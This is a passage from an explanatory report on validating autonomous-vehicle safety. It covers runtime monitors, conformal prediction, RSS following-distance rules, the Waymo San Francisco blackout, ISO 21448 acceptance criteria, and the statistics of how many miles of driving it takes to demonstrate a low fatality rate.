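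On ordinary photographs, the detector missed 35.7% of the people. With the new monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. With three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, it still missed 34% to 35%. When the new monitor was used at the same threshold on images of rain, snow and fog, the detector missed 28.6% of the people in the accepted images. Averaged over six unusual kinds of image, including cartoons and tattoos, it missed nearly two thirds. The weather result matters more for driving, because a car most needs a monitor in bad weather. These tests didn't use driving recordings, so the exact rates may not carry over to the road.

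A monitor for predictions has the advantage that it can soon compare each prediction with what happened. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes monitors that track the errors in a car's forecasts of other vehicles and look for a lasting change. One standard method keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold h. If the errors are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least e^h observations.

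Suppose the monitor makes 10 observations a second, and after a real change each one adds 0.5 to the total on average. With an alarm threshold of h = 10, the monitor takes about two seconds to detect the change, and false alarms are at least 37 minutes apart on average. With h = 15, false alarms are at least 91 hours apart on average, but detection takes about three seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 132 feet. Real forecast errors come in runs, which makes false alarms more frequent than calculated here.

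### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a guaranteed margin of error around almost any network's output. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers take n recorded cases they didn't use for training, measure how far off each prediction was and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To cover a share 1 − α of future cases, they pick the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and draw a circle with that radius around each new prediction. With 999 cases and α = 5%, the radius is the 950th smallest error.

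The guarantee is:

P(the pedestrian ends up inside the circle) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any network, although a bad network gets large circles. It requires only that the new case and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest.

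But the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 90% of the pedestrians are adults, whom the circles cover 99% of the time, and 10% are children, whom they cover only 59% of the time. The average is the guaranteed 95%. If the car drives near a school, where 40% of the pedestrians are children, the average falls to 83%. This kind of distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones. Successive frames from one drive aren't exchangeable either, because errors tend to persist from one frame to the next.

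If the perception system can tell children from adults, engineers can calibrate separately for children. Alternatively, they can widen the circles after each miss, which can bring the long-run average back to 95%, but only after the misses have happened. Rare events are also hard to cover, because covering all but one case in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded cases. With fewer, the method has to draw an infinitely large circle.

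### Rule-based limits on the planner

Engineers can also limit what a learned planner may do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye developed, is a set of explicit rules for keeping a safe distance from other road users and for responding when the distance becomes too short. For one car following another, the minimum distance is:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and w is the speed of the car ahead. The rule assumes that the following car might accelerate at up to a during its response time t and then brake at b or more, while the car ahead brakes at up to B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

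If two cars are travelling at 30 mph (44 feet per second), the safe distance between them depends on how they might accelerate and brake. In this example, the following car accelerates at 10 feet per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 15, while the car ahead brakes at 24. The following car covers 23 feet before it brakes and 80 feet while braking, and the car ahead covers 40 feet while stopping, so the safe distance is 23 + 80 − 40 = 63 feet. If the following car were also guaranteed to brake at 24, it would need only 33 feet. Mobileye wants regulators to set such values, because they determine the balance between safety and useful driving.

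If the car keeps this distance and brakes as assumed once the gap becomes too short, it can't hit the car ahead, but only if several things are true:

- Perception detects the car ahead and measures its distance and speed correctly. If that car is really doing 20 mph, the safe distance is 85 feet, so a car following at 63 feet is 22 feet too close.
- The following car responds within the time t and can brake at b, which may be impossible on ice.
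- The car ahead doesn't slow down faster than B. If it runs into a stopped truck, it will stop far more abruptly than its brakes could manage.

Mobileye claims that a vehicle that follows RSS will never cause an accident, though another driver can still run into it. The company treats perception errors separately, so the claim doesn't cover a crash caused by the car's failure to detect a pedestrian. Distance rules also can't catch every bad plan. A car can drive past a stopped school bus at a safe distance from everyone and still break the law, so that case needs its own rule.

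Checking the planner is useful even when perception is imperfect. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled a car in which both perception and the driving policy (the planner and its safety monitors) can fail. The two rarely failed on the same hazard, and it was far more common for perception to work and the driving policy to fail. This result depends on the failure rates the modellers chose, but it illustrates why engineers use several layers of protection.

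### When stopping is dangerous

An alarm is useful only if the car has something safer to do. The mildest fallback is to slow down and leave more room. The car can also pull over, or stop in its lane if it can't. But a car stopped in a freeway lane may cause a crash, and one stopped outside a fire station may delay a fire engine.

Suppose stopping in a traffic lane injures someone once in 10,000 stops, while driving on after a real alarm injures someone once in 100 cases. With the monitor described above, 1 alarm in 500 is real. If the car stopped for each of a million alarms, the stops would injure 100 people and prevent only 20 injuries. Stopping is safer only when more than 1 alarm in 100 is real. For alarms less likely to be real, a car should do something less drastic, such as slowing down slightly.

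Many robotaxis can also request advice from a person. Waymo's "fleet response" staff, for example, answer questions from its cars. Their advice can get a stuck car moving again, but people make mistakes too. One assistant wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. A company also hires enough staff for an ordinary day, when its cars need help at different times, so there may be too few when many cars need help at once.

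On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Cellular networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

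Waymo gave its own account three days later, in a post that Stanford CIS quotes. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually instructed the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

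An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and 50 assistants, and each request takes half a minute, so the assistants can answer 100 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car drives for 20 minutes between requests. The assistants receive about 39 requests a minute, and about 20 cars are stopped at any time. In a blackout, each car needs help after only 5 minutes of driving. The assistants can still release only 100 cars a minute, so about 500 cars are moving and the other 300 are stopped. A fourfold increase in how often each moving car needs help has produced 15 times as many stopped cars.

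The blackout was a common cause, like fog for two sensors, but it affected a whole fleet. Each car's fallback may have been reasonable for one car on its own. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", apparently not a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if they handle each car separately.

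Waymo has since begun updating its cars to account for region-wide power failures. This should reduce questions about dark signals, but an earthquake could create many other reasons to ask for help. Axios warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in such a disaster. If the phone network is down too, hiring more assistants won't help, and the cars will need to get out of the way on their own.

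## Setting the acceptable rate of error

Somebody has to choose how many injuries are tolerable, because testing can't determine that number. Engineers then have to turn it into a limit on something they can count, such as false braking. ISO's standards don't specify the number. They define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. Putze and colleagues note that ISO 21448 doesn't require the acceptance criterion to be numerical, although it heavily promotes numerical criteria.

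### Four rationales

ISO 21448 names four rationales that a developer can use to justify an acceptance criterion. They can lead to very different limits:

| Rationale | Standard of comparison | Example of a limit | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Human drivers | One death per 74 million miles | Developers of new systems |
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB, from the French) | Similar systems already in use | One injury crash per 1.5 million miles | Passengers and established operators |
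| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The lowest death rate of any age group | One death per billion miles | The people most exposed to the new risk |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | The cost of further safety measures | No fixed number | Whoever judges what is practicable |

Positive risk balance means that the ADS does less harm than human drivers would. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces it to a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if it promises this reduction in harm. The paper gives death rates of one per 74 million miles in the US and one per 192 million in the UK. A system that only just met the US rate would cause 2.6 times as many deaths per mile as UK traffic.

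*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes GAMAB as requiring a new system to exceed the safety and performance of existing or previous ones. If the existing system is Waymo's, whose record works out to one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, the limit is more than five times as strict as Waymo's human benchmark of one per 265,000. Each system that passes then makes the limit stricter for the next. This protects passengers, but it would also reject a new system three times as safe as human drivers, even in a city with no driverless service.

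MEM bases the limit on the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15, rather than on how well people drive. European railway engineers, who also use the principle, put that rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and let a new technical system add at most a twentieth of it, or one death per 100,000 people a year. US vehicles cover roughly 10,000 miles a year per resident. If ADSs drove all of those miles, the limit would be one death per billion miles. Even a system that cut US road deaths by 90% would exceed that limit.

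MEM can be very lax for a small fleet. If ADSs drove only 1% of the miles, the same number of deaths across the population would allow one death per 10 million miles, a far higher rate than that of human drivers. MEM's rationale makes sense only if the limit protects the most exposed person, such as someone who commutes by robotaxi every day.

Under the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), developers keep reducing risk until the next safety measure would cost too much for the risk it removes. Suppose an extra sensor costs $3,000 per car, or $9 million for a fleet of 3,000, and would prevent one minor injury over the fleet's life. A developer could reasonably leave it out. If the sensor cost $10 per car, leaving it out would be hard to defend. The limit therefore gets stricter as technology gets cheaper, and a developer can't stop improving the car just because it is safer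 than human drivers. But developers often make the first judgment of what is practicable, and they save money when they judge that a measure isn't.

Those setting the acceptable rate of error also need to know how much risk a safety measure would remove. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) proposes using the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle to decide when to stop searching for dangerous scenarios, but warns that data on human driving may not describe the risks of vehicles that drive differently.

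Developers may also use other rationales, but the only other one Betschinske and colleagues know of is "effectively no fleet incidents". Under this rationale, the tolerable rate per mile would presumably have to fall as the fleet grew, because a larger fleet has more chances of an incident.

### Which human driver?

A developer who chooses positive risk balance still has to decide which human driver to compare the car with. The average driver is the easiest to measure, since police reports and mileage statistics already exist. But this average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

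A competent and careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but nobody has a reliable crash rate for such drivers. In an invented example, drunk, distracted and reckless driving accounts for 10% of the miles and 40% of the injury crashes. The remaining driving accounts for 90% of the miles and 60% of the crashes, so its crash rate is two thirds of the average. Using that rate would change a benchmark of one injury crash per 265,000 miles to one per about 400,000 miles.

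The third option is a computer model of an attentive driver. Engineers reconstruct a dangerous situation, put the model in the car's place and calculate whether it would have avoided the crash. Waymo calls its version NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict." This method produces a result for each situation instead of a crash rate per mile. If the model would have crashed in 20 of 100 reconstructed conflicts, for instance, the ADS should crash in fewer than 20 of the same 100.

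This benchmark can expose a bad error that hardly affects a crash rate. Its weakness, as with the Santa Monica collision, is that the comparison starts only when the conflict becomes visible. Koopman criticises NIEON for this in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, citing a car that should slow down near a chaotic crowd of pedestrians. A fleet could avoid more crashes than the model would in the same conflicts and still be dangerous because it got into too many of them.

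The comparison also has to cover the same kinds of road. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU rules tie the criterion to the system's ODD. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the Turnpike. An ADS that drove only on the Turnpike could therefore beat the state average and still be more dangerous than the human drivers around it.

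Mobileye suggests that an ADS should initially go about as long between failures as a human driver, which it puts at 500,000 miles. That is close to the national average distance between police-reported crashes, but a fleet's own record should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles, about one per 300,000 miles. Using the crash figure would make the limit about 1.7 times too strict.

The vehicle can also distort the result. Koopman and Widen call one such distortion a "risk subsidy". Suppose people driving older cars have 100 crashes over some distance, people driving new cars with automatic emergency braking have 70, and an ADS in the same new cars has 90. The ADS has 10% fewer crashes than people in the older cars, but 29% more than people in the same new cars. Waymo's insurance study is reassuring here, because the reductions were nearly as large when it compared Waymo's cars with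 the latest generation of human-driven cars.

### From rear-end crashes to false braking

ISO 21448 works through an example for automatic emergency braking in a car with a human driver. The feature should prevent rear-end crashes, but it sometimes brakes for nothing, and the car behind may then run into it. ISO's benchmark is the average distance between rear-end crashes caused by human drivers:

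B = M / A

M is the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year, and A is the number of rear-end crashes that year. With invented figures of 3 trillion miles and 2 million crashes, B is 1.5 million miles. Since both statistics are uncertain, ISO suggests using the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A. If those are 3.2 trillion miles and 1.6 million crashes, B rises to 2 million miles. A safety factor of 2 then makes the limit one false braking event per 4 million miles.

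ISO also provides a correction for crashes in which a human driver braked for a good reason and was hit from behind. If these make up a quarter of the crashes and engineers exclude them, the limit becomes one false braking per 5.3 million miles.

Betschinske and colleagues interpret the example as a positive risk balance, in which the feature must not cause more potential rear-end crashes than it could prevent. They point out that the limit is too strict because it treats every false braking as a crash, although most do no harm. It is also too lenient because it assumes that the feature could prevent every rear-end crash. If the feature can prevent only half of them, the limit should be twice as strict.

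To correct the first problem, engineers can start from a tolerable rate of harm and work back to the behaviour that causes it:

R_HB = A_H / [P(S|C) × P(C|E) × P(E|HB)]

The terms, applied here to false braking, are:

- R_HB is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour, in this case false braking.
- A_H is the acceptance criterion, the highest tolerable rate of harm.
- P(E|HB) is the chance that the behaviour happens where it could cause harm, for example with another car close behind.
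- P(C|E) is the chance that nobody can control the situation, so the other car can't stop or swerve in time.
- P(S|C) is the chance that the resulting crash is severe enough to count, for example because it injures someone.

Suppose the criterion is one injury per 10 million miles. Another car is close behind in 20% of false brakings, it can't avoid a crash in 10% of those cases, and 30% of the crashes injure someone. These values are invented. The three probabilities multiply to 0.006, so about one false braking in 167 injures someone. The tolerable rate is therefore one false braking per 60,000 miles, or about 33 a week for a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week.

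Engineers can apply the same step once more to set an acceptable rate for an abnormal output inside the computer. If one in 10 false reports of a stopped car makes the car brake hard, as in the first section's example, the acceptable rate is one false report per 6,000 miles. At that rate, the fleet would make 333 false reports a week, which are far easier to count than one injury every five weeks.

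The calculation also assumes that false braking may use up the whole injury limit. In practice, the limit also has to cover other ways an ADS can hurt people, such as failing to detect a cyclist or turning across traffic. If a tenth of the limit is set aside for false braking, the tolerable rate falls to one per 600,000 miles. How to divide the limit is a design choice. Mobileye, for example, aims for its driving policy to cause no crashes, which leaves the whole limit for perception errors.

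Putze and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the three probabilities depend on the system itself. For example, an ADS that works only in traffic jams will nearly always have another car close behind, so P(E|HB) might be 0.8 instead of 0.2. The limit would then be four times stricter, at one false braking per 240,000 miles.

Estimates of P(C|E) based on data from driver-assistance features can also be too low for a driverless car. In the Tesla braking investigation, drivers often pressed the accelerator to override false braking. A driverless taxi has nobody to do that, so its false braking may last longer and give the following car less chance to avoid a crash.

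The notation also leaves out some conditions. Putze and colleagues would replace P(S|C) with P(S|C,E,HB), which covers only crashes that follow this kind of braking with another car close behind. They conclude that developers need to validate every probability in the calculation for their own system, or at least explain why a borrowed value is good enough. Betschinske and colleagues still rate the method highly, provided that developers check these assumptions.

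Counting only at-fault crashes can also distort the limit. The driver behind usually gets the blame for a rear-end crash, so a developer that counted this way could miss most of the harm from false braking. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that has twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers but is at fault in none of them. They want an ADS to do better than human drivers both in crashes where it is at fault and in crashes overall.

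### When the average hides a problem

A fleet can meet its overall limit while making the roads more dangerous for one group. Here are invented injury figures for a fleet that has driven 100 million miles:

| Injured person | Expected of human drivers | Fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupant | 300 | 100 | −67% |
| Cyclist | 20 | 15 | −25% |
| Pedestrian | 30 | 45 | +50% |
| All | 350 | 160 | −54% |

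The fleet has cut injuries by more than half, and most road users are safer. But pedestrians, who get little of the benefit and never chose to ride in a driverless car, are 50% more likely to be hurt.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes an even starker case, in which total deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double. The US has about 40,000 road deaths a year, about 7,500 of them pedestrians, so this would mean 20,000 deaths, 15,000 of them pedestrians. Koopman and Widen think this outcome would be a problem for some of the people affected, even though it saves 20,000 lives. They propose treating safety as a set of limits that a system must meet separately, with positive risk balance as only one of them.

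Koopman lists several other limits in his later essay, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, no unresolved defect that would justify a recall, and defensive driving as good as a competent professional's. Good performance on one limit can't make up for failing another. Once a system meets all of them, he sees no reason to demand perfection.

ISO 21448 requires a developer to show, besides meeting the acceptance criteria, that no known scenario puts any particular kind of road user at unreasonable risk. This requirement doesn't cover unknown scenarios, and someone still has to define "unreasonable".

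Separate limits for different severities are the easiest to justify, because otherwise a large drop in minor injuries could offset a rise in deaths. They can also change the limit on false braking. Suppose 1% of the crashes in the earlier example cause a serious injury, and the criterion for serious injuries is one per 500 million miles. The same formula then gives a limit of one false braking per 100,000 miles. The car has to meet this limit because it is stricter than the one per 60,000 miles allowed by the criterion for all injuries.

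Unlawful driving needs its own limit because it may cause too few injuries to affect any average. In the school bus example, which uses invented figures, the fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses a week and illegally passes one in 2,000, or one every few days. If one in 1,000 of those violations injures a child, the fleet will cause such an injury about once in 13 years, or once per 1.3 billion miles. Waymo's human benchmark for all injury crashes is about 5,000 times that rate, so the violations would not show up in a test that limits only total injuries.

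It is better to limit violations per encounter. If the limit were one violation per 100,000 stopped buses, the same fleet could commit one about every eight months. Deliberate violations are different because engineers can choose not to program them. Tesla had to recall a driving feature that it had designed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen argue that people would probably find such a design unreasonable even if a study showed it prevented rear-end crashes.

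When each type of error has its own limit, Waymo easily meets a limit for pedestrian injuries, but in late 2025 it would have failed any reasonable limit for illegally passing stopped school buses.

Separate limits require more driving to check, however, because each one covers fewer events than the total. More limits also mean more chances to fail through bad luck. If a safe fleet has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Somebody therefore has to choose a manageable number of groups and situations before seeing the results. Otherwise a critic could single out a group that did badly by chance, or a developer could choose the groups so that none did badly.

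The hardest objection to a strict limit for one group is that it can increase total deaths. Rejecting the system in Koopman and Widen's example would protect pedestrians but lead to 20,000 more deaths a year. Koopman accepts that meeting every limit may at first save fewer lives. His argument is much stronger when engineers can fix the problem at a reasonable cost, as they often can with a specific error, than when the only alternative to the flawed system is no system.

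### Release early or wait?

Kalra and Groves (2017) make the best-known argument for a modest safety requirement in *The Enemy of Good*. They used a model developed at RAND, a research institute, to compare road deaths under different release policies. One policy allowed automated vehicles on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

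Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release would save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. A rough calculation shows why the savings start small. If cars that are 10% safer drive 10% of US miles, they prevent about 1% of 40,000 annual road deaths, which is 400 lives a year, or 6,000 over 15 years. To save hundreds of thousands, the cars must become much safer and much more common, and early release must make that happen sooner.

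The argument therefore depends on how much developers learn from public driving that they couldn't learn in simulation or with a safety driver on board. It also depends on how people react to early crashes. If a few shocking deaths led governments to ban the cars for ten years, early release could cause more deaths than it prevented.

A margin of 10% is also hard to verify. The death rate can vary fivefold with the type of road alone, so a small mistake in the human benchmark could make a car that is 10% more dangerous look 10% safer. Koopman and Widen add that if the cars are more dangerous at first, people on the road today bear that risk, without having agreed to it, for the benefit of people in the future.

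Kalra and Groves make a good case against waiting for near-perfection once there is solid evidence that a system is safer than human drivers. Their case for releasing a system on a forecast that it is slightly safer is weaker, because their model assumes the 10% safety improvement. They also compare total deaths, which can't settle whether a system that is safer on average should go on sale with a known, fixable error.

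### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people want more than a small improvement in safety. A study in *Risk Analysis* found that the public would accept self-driving vehicles only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones (Insurance Journal, 2018). According to Koopman and Widen, people found that level tolerable, but considered about a hundred times as safe broadly acceptable. Four times as safe means 75% fewer deaths, which is the threshold for releasing the cars under one of Kalra and Groves's slower policies.

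People in the UK seem easier to satisfy. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, respondents said whether they would use a vehicle with a given level of safety:

| Compared with a competent and careful driver | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

A second survey, in February 2025, asked about allowing automated vehicles widely on UK roads. Support was nearly twice as high for vehicles that would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% as for vehicles that would leave them unchanged.

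The UK results and the 2018 study may differ partly because they use different benchmarks, and a competent and careful driver is already safer than average. But a car "slightly safer" than such a driver is probably still much less than four times as safe as the average driver. The questions also differ, because being willing to ride in a car isn't the same as accepting other people's cars on your street. Few people can picture the difference between a car that is twice as safe and one that is five times as safe, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

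A good safety record may not be enough to persuade people to accept driverless cars. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Yet UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a national survey in which over 60% of respondents said they probably or definitely wouldn't ride in a driverless car. Some may not know the safety record, and others may object for reasons that a lower crash rate wouldn't change.

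A regulator could still use the survey results to choose a safety factor. If the criterion of one injury per 10 million miles only matched human driving, the regulator could make it four times as strict. The tolerable rate of false braking would then fall from one per 60,000 miles to one per 240,000, and the fleet in the example would be allowed about 8 false brakings a week instead of 33.

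## How much driving it takes to prove a low error rate

Once developers have a tolerable rate, they have to show that their system stays below it. The most direct evidence comes from driving. If a car covers enough miles without a certain kind of event, the event is unlikely to be common. A fleet may drive enough miles in a day to show this for false braking, but showing it for deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles.

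### A test with no failures

Suppose events happen at an average rate r per mile, independently of one another. The number of events in d miles then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k events) = e^(−rd) × (rd)^k / k!

If events occur at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving d miles without one is e^(−rd). A car that brakes falsely once per 60,000 miles on average, the first limit worked out in the previous section, has a chance of e^(−1), or 37%, of driving 60,000 miles without a false braking. A clean run of that length is therefore weak evidence that a car's rate is below the limit. Over 180,000 miles, the chance falls to 5%.

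To design a test, engineers choose α, the chance they will accept that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck. Setting e^(−rd) equal to α and solving for d gives:

d = −ln(α) / r

With α = 5%, −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the car has to drive three times the average distance between events for a car exactly at the limit. Engineers call 1 − α the confidence level, here 95%. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week could finish the false-braking test in about 15 hours.

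In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to deaths. In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. At 99% it is 422 million miles. At 50%, which car makers sometimes use for components, it is 64 million, but a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have an even chance of passing. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 contains the same formula but doesn't require any particular confidence level. They report that its example uses 67%, which would mean about 102 million miles here.

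The US traffic death rate has hardly changed since 2013. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts it at 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025. Demonstrating a rate that low requires 272 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The fleet had added 50 million miles since the end of March, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). At that pace, it would have driven the remaining million or so within days.

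But those miles included a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). If that death counts, the fleet needs about 431 million miles with no further deaths.

It is debatable whether this death should count. The national rate includes deaths regardless of who caused them, so leaving this one out because the Waymo was hit from behind would favour Waymo. But the national rate counts each death only once, even when several vehicles were involved, so attributing the whole death to Waymo's miles is a bit harsh.

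The benchmark also changes from year to year. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, a clean record would have needed only 252 million miles, which Waymo's mileage exceeds. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026) gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million miles. But a half-year rate can differ from the full-year rate. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year.

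### Billions of miles to measure the rate

A clean record only puts an upper limit on the rate. To estimate the rate itself, engineers need some events to occur so they can count them. If they count x deaths, chance typically moves the count by about √x, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, they need (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the 2013 rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

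Showing that a car is safer than human drivers also takes a lot of driving when the difference is small. If a car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test at 95% confidence would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement after 5 billion miles. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the car's rate is only 5% below the human rate.

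They assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure "silly". He points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Jones is right that 100 cars is an arbitrary number, and it looks very small now that Waymo's fleet has more than 4,000, according to Clubic. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need about 44 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. But Kalra and Paddock asked whether developers could prove safety before release, and a developer with 100,000 driverless cars on public roads has already released its system.

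Proving a low rate of more common harms takes far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a test with no injuries takes 3.9 million miles, and the equivalent test for reported crashes takes 1.6 million. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving and found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026).

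According to Clubic, the same study found that the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate. That difference could be due to chance, because estimating a rate to within 4% takes about 2,400 crashes by the formula above.

In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* (2017), Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, objects to this framing. He thinks the aim should be to show that a car is unlikely to be much worse than a human driver. We license teenagers on that basis, although nobody could prove that a particular teenager is safe.

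Setting a looser limit shortens the test. If a car is really 20% safer than human drivers, showing that it is at most 20% more dangerous takes about 2.8 billion miles, compared with 11 billion to show that it is safer, because the gap between the true rate and the limit is twice as wide. But somebody has to decide that a car that may be slightly worse than human drivers is acceptable. Ruling out a terrible car takes far less driving. About 27 million miles without a death would show that a car isn't ten times as deadly as human drivers.

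### Rejecting a good car

A test that allows no failures rejects most good cars. A car twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. Statisticians call rejecting a good system a type II error and accepting a bad one a type I error.

Engineers can reduce type II errors by allowing some failures and driving further. To allow k events, they choose the distance d at which a system exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of k events or fewer:

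P(at most k events) = sum from i = 0 to k of e^(−rd) × (rd)^i / i! = α

At the 2013 death rate, the results are:

| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing if twice as safe as human drivers | Chance of passing if ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 435 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 578 million | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 711 million | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 77% | Over 99% |

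For a very safe car, allowing one death in the test instead of none raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92%, and allowing more deaths adds less. A car that is only twice as safe as human drivers still fails more often than not when three deaths are allowed, because it would be expected to be involved in about four during the test. Human drivers would be expected to be involved in nearly eight over the same distance.

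### Why a failed test can't be extended

Suppose a company plans a failure-free test of 275 million miles and has one death along the way. If it then keeps driving to 435 million miles, it can't validly claim a pass under the table's rule that allows one death, because it didn't choose that rule at the start. Switching rules after the death gives the car a second way to pass, which makes an unsafe car more likely to pass than it would be under either rule alone.

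A car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test. It has a further 2.6% chance of having one death in the first 275 million miles and none in the next 160 million, so allowing one extension raises its total chance of passing to 7.6%. If the company allows up to three extensions, with one more death permitted each time, the chance rises to about 11%. With unlimited extensions, the car would eventually pass.

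Restarting a failed test from zero without changing the car gives it another chance to pass by luck. If a car whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests. Betschinske and colleagues write that, depending on how severe the behaviour could be, engineers have to modify the system after a failure and begin a new test.

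A sequential test avoids this by setting rules in advance for stopping at any point. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Engineers choose two rates, the limit r₀ and a lower rate r₁ that a good system should achieve. After d miles and k events, they calculate how much better r₁ explains the record than r₀ does:

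L = (r₁/r₀)^k × e^((r₀ − r₁)d)

The system passes as soon as L reaches (1 − β)/α and fails as soon as L drops to β/(1 − α), where β is the chance of rejecting a system whose rate is r₁. The test continues until L reaches one of these values.

If r₀ is the human death rate of 1.09 and r₁ is half of it, with α = 5% and β = 20%, the car passes when L reaches 16 and fails when L drops to 0.21. Each death halves L, and every 127 million miles without a death doubles it. A car with no deaths therefore passes after four doublings, at 509 million miles, and each death adds another 127 million miles to the distance required. The car would fail if it had three deaths in the first 95 million miles.

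That is a longer distance without a failure than the 275 million miles of the failure-free test, but a car twice as safe as human drivers has an 80% chance of passing this test. Such a car would drive roughly 1.1 billion miles on average before a decision, compared with 1.7 billion in a fixed-length test with about the same chances of a wrong decision. Betschinske and colleagues also see the main benefit as being able to stop at any time, rather than a shorter minimum distance.

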